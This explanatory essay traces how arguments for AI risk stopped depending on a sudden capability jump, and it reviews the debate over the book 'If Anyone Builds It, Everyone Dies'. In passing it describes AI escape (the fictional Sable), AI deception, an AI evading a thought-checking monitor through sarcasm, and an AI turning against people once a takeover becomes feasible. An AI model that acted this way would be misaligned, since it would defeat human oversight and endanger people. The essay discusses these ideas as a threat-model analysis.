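Around 2019, several people noticed that the case for worrying about AI no longer depended on a sudden jump in capabilities. At a conference in January 2019, Richard Ngo was struck by how differently the participants explained their concern. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he counted at least six serious arguments, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

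Adamczewski described how the arguments had changed. Christiano and Grace no longer relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still thought that AIs with the wrong goals could cause human values to lose control of the future. Others were worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away what people value. He thought the newer arguments were less developed than Bostrom's, often amounting to a few blog posts. In particular, he found it unclear why people would not correct an AI's goals while it was still weak.

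He also asked how much people's priorities depended on a jump. Some thought a jump was probable and would change their priorities if they stopped thinking so. Others had reasons that did not involve a jump, and a third group worked on the possibility of one because they saw no better way to influence the distant future. A reader thought there was also a large fourth group, who considered a jump less than 50% likely but still likely enough to prepare for. Christiano was close to this group, since he expected a gradual takeoff but took the chance of a sudden one seriously.

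Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separated the idea that AGI will emerge suddenly from the idea that its abilities will explode after it emerges. People often discussed the two together, but warning depends mainly on the first. If AGI emerges gradually and then improves explosively, people may have years to study its predecessors, though they would have to do so before the explosion begins. Christiano's position is close to this, which helps explain how he could expect both an obvious transformation and very little time.

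The philosopher Will MacAskill said on a podcast that many prominent people no longer made Bostrom's arguments. When a field changes its reasons but keeps its conclusion, an outsider may fairly wonder whether the reasons ever mattered. Martin replied that the old and new arguments had more in common than MacAskill suggested. The original argument is about what would happen once an AI surpasses people in every relevant ability, and it leaves open what happens before then. Christiano, too, would expect a superhuman AI to improve itself rapidly if it were placed in a world with no other AI. Martin thought people had mainly become less confident that there would be a jump before AI reached that level.

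This argument supports the claim that AI is dangerous well. It gives less support to the claim that nobody will see the danger coming, because people would look for warning signs during the development leading up to dangerous AI. Anyone who no longer expects a sudden jump in capabilities therefore needs another reason to expect little warning, such as deception, disagreement or a shortage of time.

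### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and critics asked whether its argument still depended on a sudden takeoff. Clara Collier thought it did in *More Was Possible*, her review for *Asterisk*. The book says humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, meaning giving it goals that are safe for people. In her view, this assumes that existing AIs are too different from a superintelligence for researchers to learn anything useful from them. She thought people would get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

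She added that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a "village idiot" and that of Einstein, but that it had spent years there. He had told her that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that catastrophe was the most likely result even if AI improved slowly. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control, and Harms said the authors chose this order deliberately. He also said nobody expected a complete absence of warning signs. Developers were already seeing "a steady trickle of red flags", he wrote, but these were not blatant enough to work as a fire alarm. Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2017, long before reviewers challenged him to argue for catastrophe without assuming a sudden takeoff.

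Harms compared the single try to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have discovered late. Engineers already have a lot of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but a failed attempt would still kill everyone. Christiano made the same distinction in a remark that MacAskill had quoted. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they could learn nothing from experiments and failures before it.

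In a reply to Harms, Collier withdrew her claim that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needed an intelligence explosion, but maintained that it needed a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems. In the book's story, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to escape. One reader objected that Sable's ability comes from three plausible technical advances arriving in one training run, and that this had also happened with real models. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger said the book's authors had based the run on OpenAI's o3. In his view, the field regularly takes steps of that size, and they add up to fairly smooth curves. He guessed that the next such step might involve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

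Monitoring can also fail abruptly while ability grows smoothly. A reader of Harms's post imagined a humorless overseer that checks an AI's thoughts and has always understood them. If the AI begins to use sarcasm, the overseer may miss what it means, even though the AI is no more powerful. In *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a post that collects similar criticisms of the book, a reader gave the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the rubber seals in one booster had gotten too cold to hold back hot gas. Temperature changes gradually, but the seals either held or failed. The poster replied that AI safety might fail like this, but that the book needed such a failure to be almost certain.

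Bensinger's example was a ruler who thinks a general can never stage a coup because the army grows by only one soldier a day. If a coup takes 1,000 soldiers, the army on the last safe day is 0.1% smaller than on the first dangerous one. The general may behave quite differently on those two days, so years of loyal service would be poor evidence of how the general will act once a coup is possible.

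This shows that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require a jump in ability. It does require an abrupt change in what an AI gains by turning against people, and it requires safety methods that worked before that change to fail after it. Collier was right that the argument includes a sharp break, and Harms was right that the break need not be in takeoff speed. The remaining dispute is over how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

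Bensinger thought they would carry over badly. To him, a gradual takeoff was better than a sudden one only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one. MacAskill hoped that people and slightly weaker AIs could align each new system in turn. Once AI had fully automated AI research, he expected three to five years of progress in one year, with a 10% to 20% chance of a much larger explosion. He said this relatively mild forecast might explain much of why he was more optimistic than some other researchers, so takeoff speed still mattered far more to him than to Bensinger.

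Collier thought there was a wide range of ability in which AIs would surpass human experts but still be unable to take over alone. She thought the outcome would depend on how people responded, and did not claim that gradual progress would make them safe. She wrote that the argument for disaster might be plausible without a radical break, but she couldn't see how it could be certain. Harms agreed that the book had not shown disaster to be certain, and said he hoped it would persuade readers that superintelligence was extremely dangerous.
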